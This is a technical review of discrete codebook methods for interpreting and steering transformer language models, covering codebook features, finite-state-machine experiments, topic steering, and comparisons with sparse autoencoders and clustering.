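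All the information that moves from one position to another passes through the attention codebooks, because attention is the only route between positions. Each head can pass on only 91 bits, but the largest model has 24 layers with 16 heads each. The limit across the whole network is therefore much looser, and up to 24 × 16 × 91 = 34,944 bits can reach each position.

### A test with known states

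Natural text doesn't come with a list of the features a network should represent. Tamkin and colleagues therefore built TokFSM, a dataset generated by a finite-state machine, which moves between a set of states according to fixed rules. The machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten possible successors, chosen at random and equally likely. The network receives only single digits, so the sequence 18, 00, 39 appears as 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit, it has to combine digits into states and learn which states can follow.

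The researchers trained small transformers with four layers, four attention heads per layer and 128 numbers per activation vector. They measured how often the networks predicted the next digit correctly and how often they made valid transitions when generating sequences. The codebooks ranged from 2,000 to 20,000 codes.

| Codebooks on | k | Loss | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
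| Nothing (original) | – | 1.179 | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 1.180 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 1.269 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 1.204 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 1.183 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 1.178 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the individual codes of the network in the third row, in which every head and every MLP block outputs a single code. Its next-digit accuracy was only about one point below the original's, but more than a third of its transitions were invalid. Next-digit accuracy is a poor guide here because the machine moves at random, so even a perfect model would often predict the wrong digit. The network had still learned a good deal about the machine, since a randomly chosen state would be valid only 10 per cent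 of the time.

With k = 128, the network performed almost as well as the original, but each codebook's output was a sum of 128 codes. So the network that learned the task least well has the codes that are easiest to study.

In that network, the researchers found "state codes" in the last three MLP layers. Each switches on at the second digit of a particular state, so one responds to the 0 in 40 but not to other zeros. The researchers also found "state-plus-digit codes", which respond to a particular digit after a particular state, such as an 8 after state 04. The machine allows 686 such combinations.

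The researchers treated each state code as a detector to measure how well it identified states. Precision is the share of a detector's responses that are correct, and recall is the share of the state's occurrences that it detects. They compared each code with the neuron that had the highest precision at the same recall. The codes had an average precision of 97.1 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best neurons.

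Tamkin and colleagues present this as progress against superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. The MLP layer's output has 128 neurons, enough for each of the 100 states to have its own, so the states did not require superposition. The 686 combinations of state and digit outnumber the neurons, so their codes are better evidence of such progress.

### Swapping one state for another

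The researchers then tested whether the network used these codes. They ran it on a sequence, replaced the active code with the code for a different state, and recomputed the rest of the network. If the codes represent the states they are labelled with, the prediction should change to the digits that can follow the new state.

On average over 500 random pairs, replacing the state codes in the MLP layers moved the predictions almost entirely to the target state. Replacing the state-plus-digit codes had an even stronger effect, making the predictions almost identical to those for the target. Changing the codes in only one MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. The network apparently stores the state in several MLP layers at once, so a researcher who changed only one could wrongly conclude that its code had little to do with the state.

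The swaps are stronger causal evidence than the replacement experiments on Mimi's speech codes, which showed only that removing information caused errors. Random damage would change the network's predictions but would be unlikely to move them towards one particular state out of 100. Together with the precision scores, the swaps are strong evidence that these codes represent states in this network.

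### Why codes merge in later layers

Some codes were less specific. Tamkin and colleagues called a code pure if it responded to only one state, or to only one combination of state and digit. Most codes in early layers were pure, but fewer were in later layers. When two combinations shared a code, the sets of digits that could follow them were much more similar than those for a random pair.

The machine's layout helps explain this. Each of its 100 states has ten possible successors, which makes 1,000 transitions, and these fall into 686 combinations of current state and first digit of the successor. The average combination therefore allows about 1.5 successors, so more than half must allow exactly one. Suppose state 23 followed by a 5 must continue with a 7, and so must state 81 followed by a 2. The network has to distinguish the two cases while computing what can follow, but after that both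 require the same prediction. The last MLP layer used only 247 codes, so it could not have distinguished all 686 combinations.

The researchers suggest that the network shifts from identifying the state to preparing its prediction. If so, a code in a late layer may stand for "the next digit is 7". It would look like an arbitrary mixture if its inputs were labelled by state, but might look consistent if they were labelled by the next digit. The labels therefore have to match what the layer represents, and a low purity score may only mean that they don't.

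### Unused and rare codes

Each codebook in this network had 10,000 codes, of which the network used between 11 and 3,071. Across all 20 codebooks, it used 13,855 of the 200,000 codes (7 per cent) on a test set of about 1.3 million digits. The codebook with 11 active codes was in the first MLP layer, where the codes identified the current digit.

Starting with a smaller codebook gave lower accuracy, even though some codes in the larger one went unused. Tamkin and colleagues infer that the unused codes play some role during training. A large random codebook may make it more likely that some code starts close to each useful position, but they did not test this.

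Code usage was also very uneven in a language model trained on children's stories, roughly following a power law in which a few codes occur very often and most occur very rarely. Word frequencies in ordinary text have a similar distribution, so uneven usage is not necessarily a training failure. But it makes the codes harder to interpret, because a rare code has few examples to read and a very common one may respond to too many things to have a simple label.

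### Accuracy on natural text

Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned two language models with codebooks. The smaller had one layer and 21 million parameters, and they trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that a language model had generated. The larger was a Pythia model with 24 layers and 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset. The results for the larger model were:

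| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, fine-tuned without codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| 410M, attention codebooks, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| 410M, MLP codebooks in 16 groups, k = 64 | 2.57 | 48.46% |
| 160M, fine-tuned without codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% |

The researchers examined the codes of the model with k = 8. This model lost 3.8 percentage points of accuracy, making it only as accurate as an ordinary model less than half its size. The decline is clearer in the probability that the model gave to the correct token, whose geometric mean fell from 9.0 to 6.5 per cent.

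Codebooks on the MLP blocks reduced accuracy more, and raising k brought diminishing returns. Splitting each block's output into 16 parts, each with its own codebook, as in product quantisation, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Fine-tuning the TinyStories model without codebooks raised its accuracy from 56.22 to 59.27 per cent. Fine-tuning it with codebooks at k = 8 raised accuracy only to 57.91 per cent, so that improvement came from the further training on the stories.

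A language model can produce usable text when codes carry everything that one position receives from another. But the model with attention codebooks doesn't run entirely on codes, because its MLP blocks still add continuous vectors to the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues report no accuracy for a language model with codebooks on both attention and MLP blocks, and on TokFSM only that combination caused serious trouble at low k.

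The codebooks also make the model slower, because every head has to compare its output with 10,000 codes. In the researchers' speed test, the 410M model fell from 14.8 to 4.6 tokens a second, a drop of 69 per cent. Using FAISS, a software library for fast similarity search, raised the speed to 7.2. The model also needs more memory, because storing 10,000 codes of 64 numbers for each of 384 heads adds about 246 million parameters, more than half as many as the original network had.

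### What the language-model codes respond to

The researchers read the text around the tokens that switched on each code. In the Wikipedia model, they found codes for months after a preposition, names beginning with B, years in the 2000s and units of area. In the story model, they found codes for fighting, negative emotions and fire. Some of these codes correspond to spelling or grammar, and others to subject matter.

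A code could also switch on next to the relevant word instead of at it. One code for fighting responded to "the" but not to the neighbouring word "quarrel". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. This complicates the counting methods used for speech codes, because a table pairing each code with the word at its position would match this code to "the". Counting over a window of several words would find the connection with fighting but would also produce more chance matches, so the shuffled baseline would need the same window.

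To compare codes with neurons, the researchers collected codes with simple, readable patterns and wrote a text-search rule for each one, such as a rule matching any four-digit number beginning with 2. They scored each code against its rule and searched for the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall. The codes' average precision was more than 30 per cent higher than that of these neurons.

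This comparison favours codes, because the researchers chose patterns that some code was already known to fit. They acknowledge the bias but argue that searching all the neurons reduces it. That search gives neurons a fair chance at each pattern, but it doesn't remove the bias in the choice of patterns. A fairer test would take features from elsewhere, such as parts of speech or a dictionary's subject labels, and find the best code and neuron for each. The researchers could also have collected readable neurons and looked for codes that matched them.

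Hand-picked examples also can't show what share of the codebook is readable. The Wikipedia model has 3.84 million codes across 384 attention codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues say that most codes in the one-layer models were interpretable but many in the larger models were not, and they give no percentages. In their online summary, *codebook features*, they say that many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable "at a glance" and leave open whether more effort would reveal their meaning. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which presents another way to make transformers sparse, criticises the work for relying mainly on qualitative judgements. That criticism is fair for the language models, but less so for TokFSM, where the researchers measured precision, purity and the effects of swaps.

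### Steering the topic

To find codes that might control the topic of a text, Tamkin and colleagues looked for ones that switched on for more than half the tokens in a passage. They read further examples and kept the codes that seemed to follow a single topic. They then switched these codes on at every token of a prompt and every token the model generated.

The milder of two interventions replaced only the least similar of the eight active codes in a head, or the least similar few if that head had several codes for the topic. The stronger one replaced all eight with copies of a single topic code. The table shows the share of generated texts that mentioned each topic.

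| Topic (Wikipedia model) | No steering | Some codes replaced | All eight codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Movie | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Song | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

For football, the milder intervention used 18 topic codes in eight heads. The stronger one changed the same eight of the model's 384 heads, about 2 per cent, and nearly every text then mentioned the topic. With the football codes on, the opening "The war was fought" led to a passage about American football in 1946. In the story model, the milder intervention raised mentions of dragons from 2.5 to 65 per cent and of fire from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Although the codes were on from the start, the topic often appeared only many words into a text, where it fitted the context.

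The stronger intervention also gives the head eight copies of one code, which never happens in normal use because the quantiser always selects eight different codes. The head's output then carries no information about the actual text. This may explain part of the larger effect, since there is less other information to dilute the topic, but it could also make the text worse. The researchers did not measure fluency, but they describe the steered stories as often incoherent though mostly grammatical.

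Topic is also easy to steer. A text counted as a success if it contained a word from a short list, and for video games the only word on the list was "game", which could also refer to a football match. The football list included "player", "league" and "trophy", which suit many other sports. Making a few related words more frequent is enough to pass this test, whereas the TokFSM swaps had to produce the right predictions for one state out of 100. Switching on the song codes and counting mentions of football would have been a useful control for how specific the effects were. The researchers also didn't compare the codes with a simple prompt such as "Write about football".

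They note that they had not tried to steer sentiment, style or logical flow. The conference version of the paper, *Codebook Features* (2024), adds pronoun gender as a steering target. This is a narrower target than topic, because the pronoun has to change while the subject of the text stays the same.

### A new network or an explanation of the old one

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning with codebooks produces a different network. Their experiments indicate how much the network has to change. They tried freezing the original network and training only the codebooks, either on the language-model loss or on the reconstruction term alone. The table gives next-token accuracy for the two language models and the share of valid transitions for TokFSM. All the codebooks were on attention heads.

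| Training | TinyStories | WikiText-103 | TokFSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and codebooks together | 57.91% | 46.16% | 96.39% |
| Codebooks only, language-model loss | 47.08% | 31.22% | 58.48% |
| Codebooks only, reconstruction loss | 51.73% | 28.35% | 43.44% |

The first WikiText figure differs slightly from the 46.68 per cent in the main results, but that difference is far smaller than the gap to the frozen versions. Without fine-tuning, the codes did not carry much of the information the Wikipedia model needed. The codebook model's good performance therefore depends on the rest of the network adapting to the codes, so a code for months in this model is weak evidence that the original had a separate unit for months. The researchers did not tune each alternative exhaustively, so better training might narrow the gap.

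The objection matters less to someone who intends to use the codebook model itself. Its codes are part of the computation, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong about what the model does. However, the codebook model is less accurate and slower, and nobody has explained many of the Wikipedia model's codes.

Several later projects leave the language model unchanged and fit codes to its activations. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trains VQ-VAEs on the hidden states of a frozen model, and *REAL* (2025) trains a vector-quantised autoencoder on each attention head to find where steering would work best. This lets researchers study the original model, but the codes may leave out information that the model uses.

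### Successors since 2025

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replicated the codebook-features experiments or applied the method to a language model with more than 410 million parameters. Researchers have continued to build language models with interpretable parts, but mostly without on-or-off codes. *TopK Language Models* (2025) reports that models perform well when all but the last two layers keep only their k strongest activations. These activations keep their magnitudes, so they are sparse but not discrete.

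The closest successor is the ParityTransformer, described in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained versions with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They cite codebook features as a similar design but object that wide codebooks in every layer are inefficient. Their model has a sparse bottleneck before every MLP block and computes each feature's direction from its index instead of storing a codebook. Each number in the direction is positive if a chosen subset of the index's binary digits contains an even number of ones, and negative if it contains an odd number. For index 5, or 101 in binary, the first and third digits contain two ones, so that subset gives a positive number, while the first and second digits contain one and give a negative number.

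The directions are therefore fixed before training, like the grid in finite scalar quantisation. Each active feature also has a strength, which can be positive or negative. Mack and colleagues found that the positive and negative sides of a feature usually correspond to unrelated concepts, so they treat each side as a separate feature.

Computing the directions reduces the extra training time but does not eliminate it. The larger ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens of training to match an ordinary transformer trained on 3 billion, and each token took about 1.2 times as long. Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much computing time overall as it does for an ordinary model. Codebook features avoided most of this extra training by starting from a trained network.

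The ParityTransformer was also better tested than the earlier language models. Mack and colleagues compared its features with those of sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary transformers of similar ability. On three standard tasks, such as choosing the right gendered pronoun, changing the model's answer took fewer edits with the ParityTransformer's features. When they steered the models towards a concept, the ParityTransformer scored higher for the concept's presence in the text, at about 0.23 compared with 0.18, and lost fluency more slowly as the steering grew stronger. However, it scored lower on automated interpretability, at 0.80 compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder, so features that give better control are not necessarily easier to describe.

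In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts and trained the model to represent these as directions that contribute to its output. A user can strengthen or weaken a concept to steer the text. They report that the model came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its labelled concepts came from a list made in advance, whereas codebook features are learned without labels, so its success doesn't show that a learned codebook would work at that size.

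Discrete codes can also serve as prediction targets for a language model. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) averages the activation vectors of neighbouring tokens, quantises the averages with several codebooks side by side, and trains the model to predict the next set of codes. The paper calls these codes "concepts", but the name reflects their role as targets covering several tokens. The part of the model that predicts them still takes continuous vectors as input.

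## Do codes describe a language model better than continuous directions?

Most interpretability work describes a language model's activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A codebook fitted to the unchanged model is an alternative. An SAE describes each activation vector by several features and their strengths, while a codebook normally gives it a single index.

### Directions and points

An SAE has an encoder that computes the strength of every feature and a decoder that rebuilds the activation vector from those strengths:

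h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, h is the list of strengths, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the output is a sum of directions multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant vector. An SAE usually has many more features than x has numbers. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, used 24,576 features for vectors of 768 numbers. Training minimises

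‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the strengths. This second term puts a price on every active feature, so most strengths are zero for any given word. A TopK SAE drops the term and keeps only the k largest strengths.

Suppose an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.7, −0.7), and its encoder uses the same directions with a bias of −0.1. For the vector (0.8, 0.3), the encoder computes 0.7, 0.2 and −0.87, and ReLU sets the last to 0. The table compares this SAE with the four-code example from the earlier sections. The table's second vector points the same way as the first but is 1.5 times as long.

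| Description | Output for (0.8, 0.3) | Output for (1.2, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | (0.7, 0.2) | (1.1, 0.35) |
| TopK SAE, k = 1 | (0.7, 0) | (1.1, 0) |
| TopK SAE, k = 1, with the strength set to 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Codebook | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The last two rows agree because the methods are closely related. The nearest code c to a vector x is the one with the largest x · c − ½‖c‖², which is a dot product plus a bias, the same form that an SAE's encoder computes for each feature. A codebook is therefore a special case of a TopK SAE, with one active feature at a fixed strength.

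In the first two rows, a feature is a direction. A vector can have a large or small component along it, and can have components along several directions at once. In the last two rows, a feature is a point, which is either selected or not.

### The case for points

One argument for points is that weak activations can carry information that researchers miss. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* gives the example of a feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. In the top 70% of its activation range, the feature responds to explanatory notes in Python code. In the bottom 30%, it responds to many other kinds of text. A researcher who read only the strongest examples would call it a Python feature, but the decoder uses the weak activations too.

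Tamkin and colleagues make this argument for codebooks. They cite earlier speculation that weakly active neurons can carry information between layers unnoticed, even when the neurons look interpretable. Codes are either on or off, so they have no weak activations for a researcher to overlook.

Points also remove the need for a threshold. To count how often an SAE feature is present, a researcher has to decide how strong it must be. In the example, feature 1 is present in both (0.8, 0.3) and (1.2, 0.45) if the threshold is 0.5, but only in the second if the threshold is 1.

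However, a codebook also has cut-off points, which are the borders between its cells. Training sets these borders, but the researcher still has to choose the number of codes. When the language model is frozen, a codebook doesn't remove the hidden information. Describing (0.8, 0.3) as code 2 leaves out the remainder (−0.2, 0.3), but the model's later layers still receive it. Later layers lose the remainder at that point only in a network that computes with its codes, such as a codebook language model.

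### The case against points

Some properties come in degrees. "Decent", "good" and "superb" express increasing praise, and an SAE could represent all three with one direction at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. A codebook needs a code for each level, and the indices don't show that the levels belong to one scale. The codes' vectors can show this if they lie roughly on a line, but finding that line amounts to recovering the direction.

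A second objection is that one code may have to represent several features. A word can be plural, part of a quotation and hostile in tone at once. An SAE can represent these three features separately, while a codebook with one code per word needs an entry for that combination or must leave out part of it. Tamkin and colleagues avoid this by adding up several codes, but then no single index identifies the activation. Another reply is that a codebook only needs entries for combinations that occur, but this doesn't help if features combine freely rather than in a few fixed bundles.

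Conversely, one feature may be spread over many codes. If hostility occurs with a hundred different kinds of word, a researcher who wants to detect or remove it may have to find a hundred codes. Garg and colleagues make the same criticism of SAEs, whose features often split a concept between them. Splitting alone therefore doesn't favour either method, though a codebook with one code per word can't separately represent what those words share.

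### Removing the strengths from an SAE

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* tests what the strengths are worth by removing them and keeping the rest of the method:

x̂ = W_dec Binarise[TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)] + b_dec

Binarise replaces every positive strength with 1. Unlike a codebook with one code per word, it still allows k features to be active together, so it tests the effect of losing degrees of strength without also losing combinations of features. The researchers trained it with a straight-through estimator based on a smooth S-shaped curve.

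Most of their experiments used skip-transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input and include an extra linear path. To measure how interpretable a feature was, they gave a language model 40 passages that activated the feature and asked it to explain what the feature represented. The model then had to use this explanation to tell 50 other activating passages from 50 random ones. In a second version of the test, it had to judge whether a highlighted word activated the feature. Results were scored with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

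On SmolLM2-135M, making the features binary by removing their strengths gave equal or better scores for highlighted words at every layer and every k tested. But when the researchers weighted each feature by how often it was active, the binary features often scored worse than the continuous ones. Some binary features were active nearly all the time. In one layer, the most frequently active binary feature was on for more than half of all words and had no recognisable meaning, while no continuous feature was on for more than 10 per cent.

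The researchers suspect that training moved information from weak activations into these frequent features. They suggest that some mixing of meanings may be impossible to remove from neural activations, though they say they cannot prove it. Binary features also reconstructed the activations less accurately and harmed the language model's predictions more when they replaced the original computation. The researchers don't recommend binary features for most purposes.

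Their results for the larger SmolLM2-1.7B are more favourable to binary features:

| Test | Weighting of features | Binary F1 | Continuous F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | Equal | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Whole passages | Equal | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Highlighted words | By frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Whole passages | By frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Here the binary features scored higher even after weighting. This result comes from a single training run, so it can't overturn the results of the three runs on the smaller model, but it weakens the claim that the hidden information always reappears elsewhere. The scores are also too high. One binary feature with perfect scores was explained as "the verb 'search' or its variants", but it did not activate on several occurrences of those words. The test missed this because it compared passages where the feature was active with random ones, which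 rarely mention searching.

In a separate test of how well a few features could identify a concept, binary skip-transcoders scored higher than continuous ones in three of four layers, with 66.9 against 60.3 in layer 9. Feature strengths may therefore not be needed to recognise what an activation represents, although they clearly help to reconstruct it.

### A codebook between two layers

Garg and colleagues go further and describe each word with a single code. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, is a VQ-VAE that takes activations from one layer of a language model and predicts those of a later layer. Later layers repeat much of what earlier ones have added to the residual stream. The researchers expected a codebook placed between two layers to merge these duplicates. It works as follows:

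1. The encoder mixes the lower layer's activation x with a transformed version of it, as (1 − α)x + α·LN(Wx + b). LN rescales the numbers to a standard range. Training sets α, which cannot exceed 0.5, so at least half of the weight stays on the original activation.
2. The quantiser has 400 codes. During training, it draws one of the five nearest at random and favours the closer ones. Moving averages update the codes.
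3. The decoder, a six-layer transformer, receives the sequence of codes and also the encoder's unquantised outputs. From these it predicts the higher layer's activations.

The random choice in step 2 made little difference. On one dataset, always taking the nearest code gave a perplexity of 207, and choosing at random from the nearest five gave 211.

The researchers applied the method to four language models. They fine-tuned the two older ones, BERT and RoBERTa, for classification, and only prompted LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and comments as toxic or not, and sorted news stories into four topics. For BERT and RoBERTa, the codebook connected layer 8 to layer 12.

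### Removing a code's direction

To test whether the codes mattered, Garg and colleagues found the word that most influenced the language model's answer and looked up its code. They removed the direction of that code from a vector representing the whole sentence. A small classifier, trained on intact sentence vectors, then predicted the label from what remained. The table shows the percentage drop in its accuracy. The clustering method groups activations hierarchically. For the SAEs, the researchers removed the directions of the ten strongest features.

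| Task | Model | Clustering | Single-layer VQ-VAE | Single-layer SAE | Cross-layer SAE | CLVQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 28.6 | 92.8 | 74.7 | 50.3 | 93.2 |
| | BERT | 6.0 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 |
| | LLaMA | 14.1 | 11.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.3 |
| | Qwen | 22.8 | 29.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 30.0 |
| Toxic comments | RoBERTa | 38.3 | 1.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | 32.8 |
| | BERT | 15.8 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 18.0 |
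| | LLaMA | 7.5 | 9.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| | Qwen | 23.6 | 28.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30.1 |
| News | RoBERTa | 46.7 | 86.1 | 81.8 | 54.9 | 86.4 |
| | BERT | 10.5 | 10.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 13.0 |
| | LLaMA | 4.7 | 1.8 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| | Qwen | 15.0 | 19.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 15.1 |

CLVQ-VAE had the largest effect in five of the twelve settings, more than any other method. But its headline result of 93.2 per cent is almost the same as the 92.8 per cent for an ordinary VQ-VAE, which reconstructs a single layer. Connecting two layers made a large difference in only two settings, BERT on film reviews and RoBERTa on toxic comments. For BERT on news, both SAEs did far better than either codebook.

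The size of the drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret. For RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy fell from 87.8 to 5.9 per cent. A classifier with no information about sentiment would be right about half the time, so the removal must have reversed nearly every correct answer.

For example, suppose the second number in a sentence vector represents sentiment, with positive reviews at (1, 0.5) and negative ones at (1, −0.5). The most influential word in a positive review expresses sentiment more strongly, and its code is (1, 1). Removing that direction from (1, 0.5) leaves (0.25, −0.25), which the classifier labels negative. Likewise, removing the code (1, −1) from a negative review leaves (0.25, 0.25), which it labels positive. Accuracy falls to zero, although the second number still separates the two kinds of review perfectly.

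An accuracy below chance therefore shows that the codes differ between the labels, but not that removing them deleted the sentiment. Removing SAE features from BERT's representation of the news left an accuracy of 26.6 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four topics. Successful deletion should produce a result like this, but ranking by lowest accuracy favours reversal over deletion.

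The researchers' controls make the picture more complicated. On RoBERTa's film reviews, removing a random direction left accuracy at 81.9 per cent, and removing other codes in use left it at 62.0. The effect of the chosen code was therefore mostly specific to it. On Qwen, other codes did much of the same damage:

| Task (Qwen) | Original accuracy | Other codes removed | Chosen code removed |
|---|---|---|---|
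| Film reviews | 87.3% | 70.6% | 61.1% |
| Toxic comments | 83.1% | 65.2% | 58.1% |
| News | 88.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% |

Other codes accounted for about two thirds of the fall on film reviews and had a larger effect than the chosen code on news. This is probably because any average of activation vectors includes a shared component. For the SAEs, the researchers removed encoder weights, which need not include that component. They attribute the SAEs' near-zero scores on LLaMA and Qwen to concepts splitting across features, but the difference in removed vectors could explain some of the gap.

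### Language-model judges and human readers

Garg and colleagues also had four language models rate how well each method's concept explained a prediction, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). They gave the models a code's most frequent words or example sentences.

| Method | Mean rating | Pairwise win rate |
|---|---|---|
| CLVQ-VAE | 1.89 | 66.7% |
| Single-layer VQ-VAE | 1.82 | 44.4% |
| Cross-layer SAE | 1.80 | 44.4% |
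| Clustering | 1.68 | 44.4% |

CLVQ-VAE won 66.7 per cent of the pairwise comparisons between average ratings, where an average method would win 50 per cent. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this figure as the share of comparisons in which the judges ranked CLVQ-VAE first. The ratings are close together, and all fall below 2, which the instructions define as "fair". The judges agreed strongly on toxic comments but only weakly on film reviews and news.

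The human study compared CLVQ-VAE only with clustering. Fourteen people looked at word clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews, without seeing the sentences. From each cloud, they guessed whether the language model had classified the sentence as positive or negative. They were right 78 per cent of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54 per cent with clustering, which is little better than chance. They were also more confident with CLVQ-VAE and agreed with one another more.

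The language model had misclassified about half the sentences, so readers couldn't succeed just by working out the correct label. But everyone judged the same 19 sentences, and a gap of 24 percentage points is fewer than five sentences. The study shows that people can infer the model's answer more easily from a code's words than from a cluster's. It doesn't compare codes with continuous directions, because readers weren't shown any SAE features.

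### Information that bypasses the codebook

The decoder in CLVQ-VAE receives the encoder's unquantised outputs as well as the codes, so information can reach the higher layer without passing through the codebook. In principle, the decoder could make no use of the codes. The moving averages would still place the codes at the centres of groups of encoder outputs, which stay fairly close to the lower layer's activations. The codes would then resemble the centres found by k-means on the lower layer, which may be why the single-layer VQ-VAE often does almost as well.

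Garg and colleagues argue that the extra channel helps by carrying low-level detail, which leaves the codebook free to represent distinct concepts. They tested this by training versions whose decoder received only codes. In seven of nine settings, the original version's codes had a larger effect on the classifier. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy after removing codes was 53.1 per cent with the extra channel and 75.6 per cent without it. The original version's code vectors were also usually less alike. For RoBERTa on film reviews, their average cosine similarity was 0.75, compared with 0.92 without the channel.

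These results suggest that the extra channel makes the codes more distinct. They don't show how much of the language model's computation the codes describe. The stricter version, in which the codes have to carry all the information, gave weaker results in most settings. A direct test would shuffle the codes between words, keep the unquantised input unchanged, and measure how much worse the decoder's predictions become.

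### Concepts or the classifier's answer

Garg and colleagues cite the codes' agreement with the task's labels as evidence that the codes represent concepts. With RoBERTa, the word "entertainment" gets one code in a negative film review and another in a positive one. The first code occurs in negative reviews 91 per cent of the time, and the second occurs in positive reviews 97 per cent of the time, so the codes depend on more than the word. But the researchers had fine-tuned RoBERTa to separate these two labels, and its layer 8 may already partly encode the label it will predict. A code could then mean little more than that the word appears in a review the model will classify as positive.

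The average purity of the codes in this setting was 0.69, which the researchers compare with 0.50 for random assignment. That baseline is too low for rare codes. The researchers included codes with as few as five words, and five words drawn at random from two equally common labels have an expected purity of 0.69. The baseline for common codes is much closer to 0.50, so the real codes may well beat chance, but by less than 0.19.

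Another result fits the idea that fine-tuning explains part of the match. In RoBERTa, among pairs of film reviews with some vocabulary in common, those with the same label shared 4.3 times as many codes as those with different labels. The ratio was only 1.09 in Qwen and 1.05 in LLaMA, which the researchers had not fine-tuned. However, it was also low in the fine-tuned BERT, at 1.29, so fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

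Some codes do make distinctions within a label. In one example, RoBERTa misclassified a positive review that praised actors for their impressions of Marlon Brando and Sharon Stone. The code's words included "fake", "parody", "imitation" and "ripped". These words are more informative than a negative label because they suggest that the model treated imitation as a fault. To find out how common such codes are, researchers could test whether codes predict other differences between reviews with the same label, such as whether they discuss the acting or the plot.

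### A codebook as a replacement for clustering

The same four researchers tried a simpler design in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (VQLC). It reconstructs a single layer, and its decoder receives only the codes, so no information bypasses the codebook. The main aim was to find concepts like those from clustering at a lower cost. The researchers measured time and memory on activation vectors from Qwen:

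| Method | Time for 500,000 vectors | Memory for 500,000 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| VQLC | about 9 minutes | 2.5 GB |
| K-means | about 7 minutes | 17.5 GB |
| Hierarchical clustering | failed (3.5 hours for 100,000) | failed (229 GB for 200,000) |

Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of vectors, so doubling the data quadruples the work. VQLC needs little memory because it processes the data in small batches. K-means can also run in batches, which would remove much of VQLC's advantage over it.

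VQLC's concepts were about as good as those from clustering, and sometimes better. In the removal test, which uses the language model's own confidence instead of a separate classifier, VQLC's clearest lead was for LLaMA on toxic comments, where confidence changed by 0.123 with VQLC, 0.080 with hierarchical clustering and 0.050 with k-means. For BERT on film reviews, the three methods scored between 0.495 and 0.508, with VQLC last. Language-model judges gave VQLC the best average rank in eight of twelve settings. K-means won one setting, LLaMA on news, by a wide margin, but the judges agreed poorly there.

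The number of codes made little difference. For RoBERTa on news, the confidence change was 0.720 with 200 codes, 0.729 with 400 and 0.712 with 800, so this test gives no strong reason to think the model has 400 concepts rather than 200 or 800.

VQLC also includes a fairer comparison with SAEs, because the researchers used averages of activation vectors for both methods. For the SAE, they grouped words by their strongest feature and removed each group's average activation. In a separate test, they switched off the five strongest features directly. The table shows the changes in confidence on a newer Qwen model.

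| Task | VQLC | Average for the strongest SAE feature | Five SAE features switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.207 |
| Toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.327 |
| Film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.062 |

VQLC beat the averaged SAE features on every task, so its advantage doesn't come only from removing averages. But switching off SAE features had a slightly larger effect than VQLC on toxic comments, and also a larger effect on news with another model, Gemma (0.229 to 0.180). Some of the effect of switching off SAE features could come from errors in the SAE's reconstruction of the activation.

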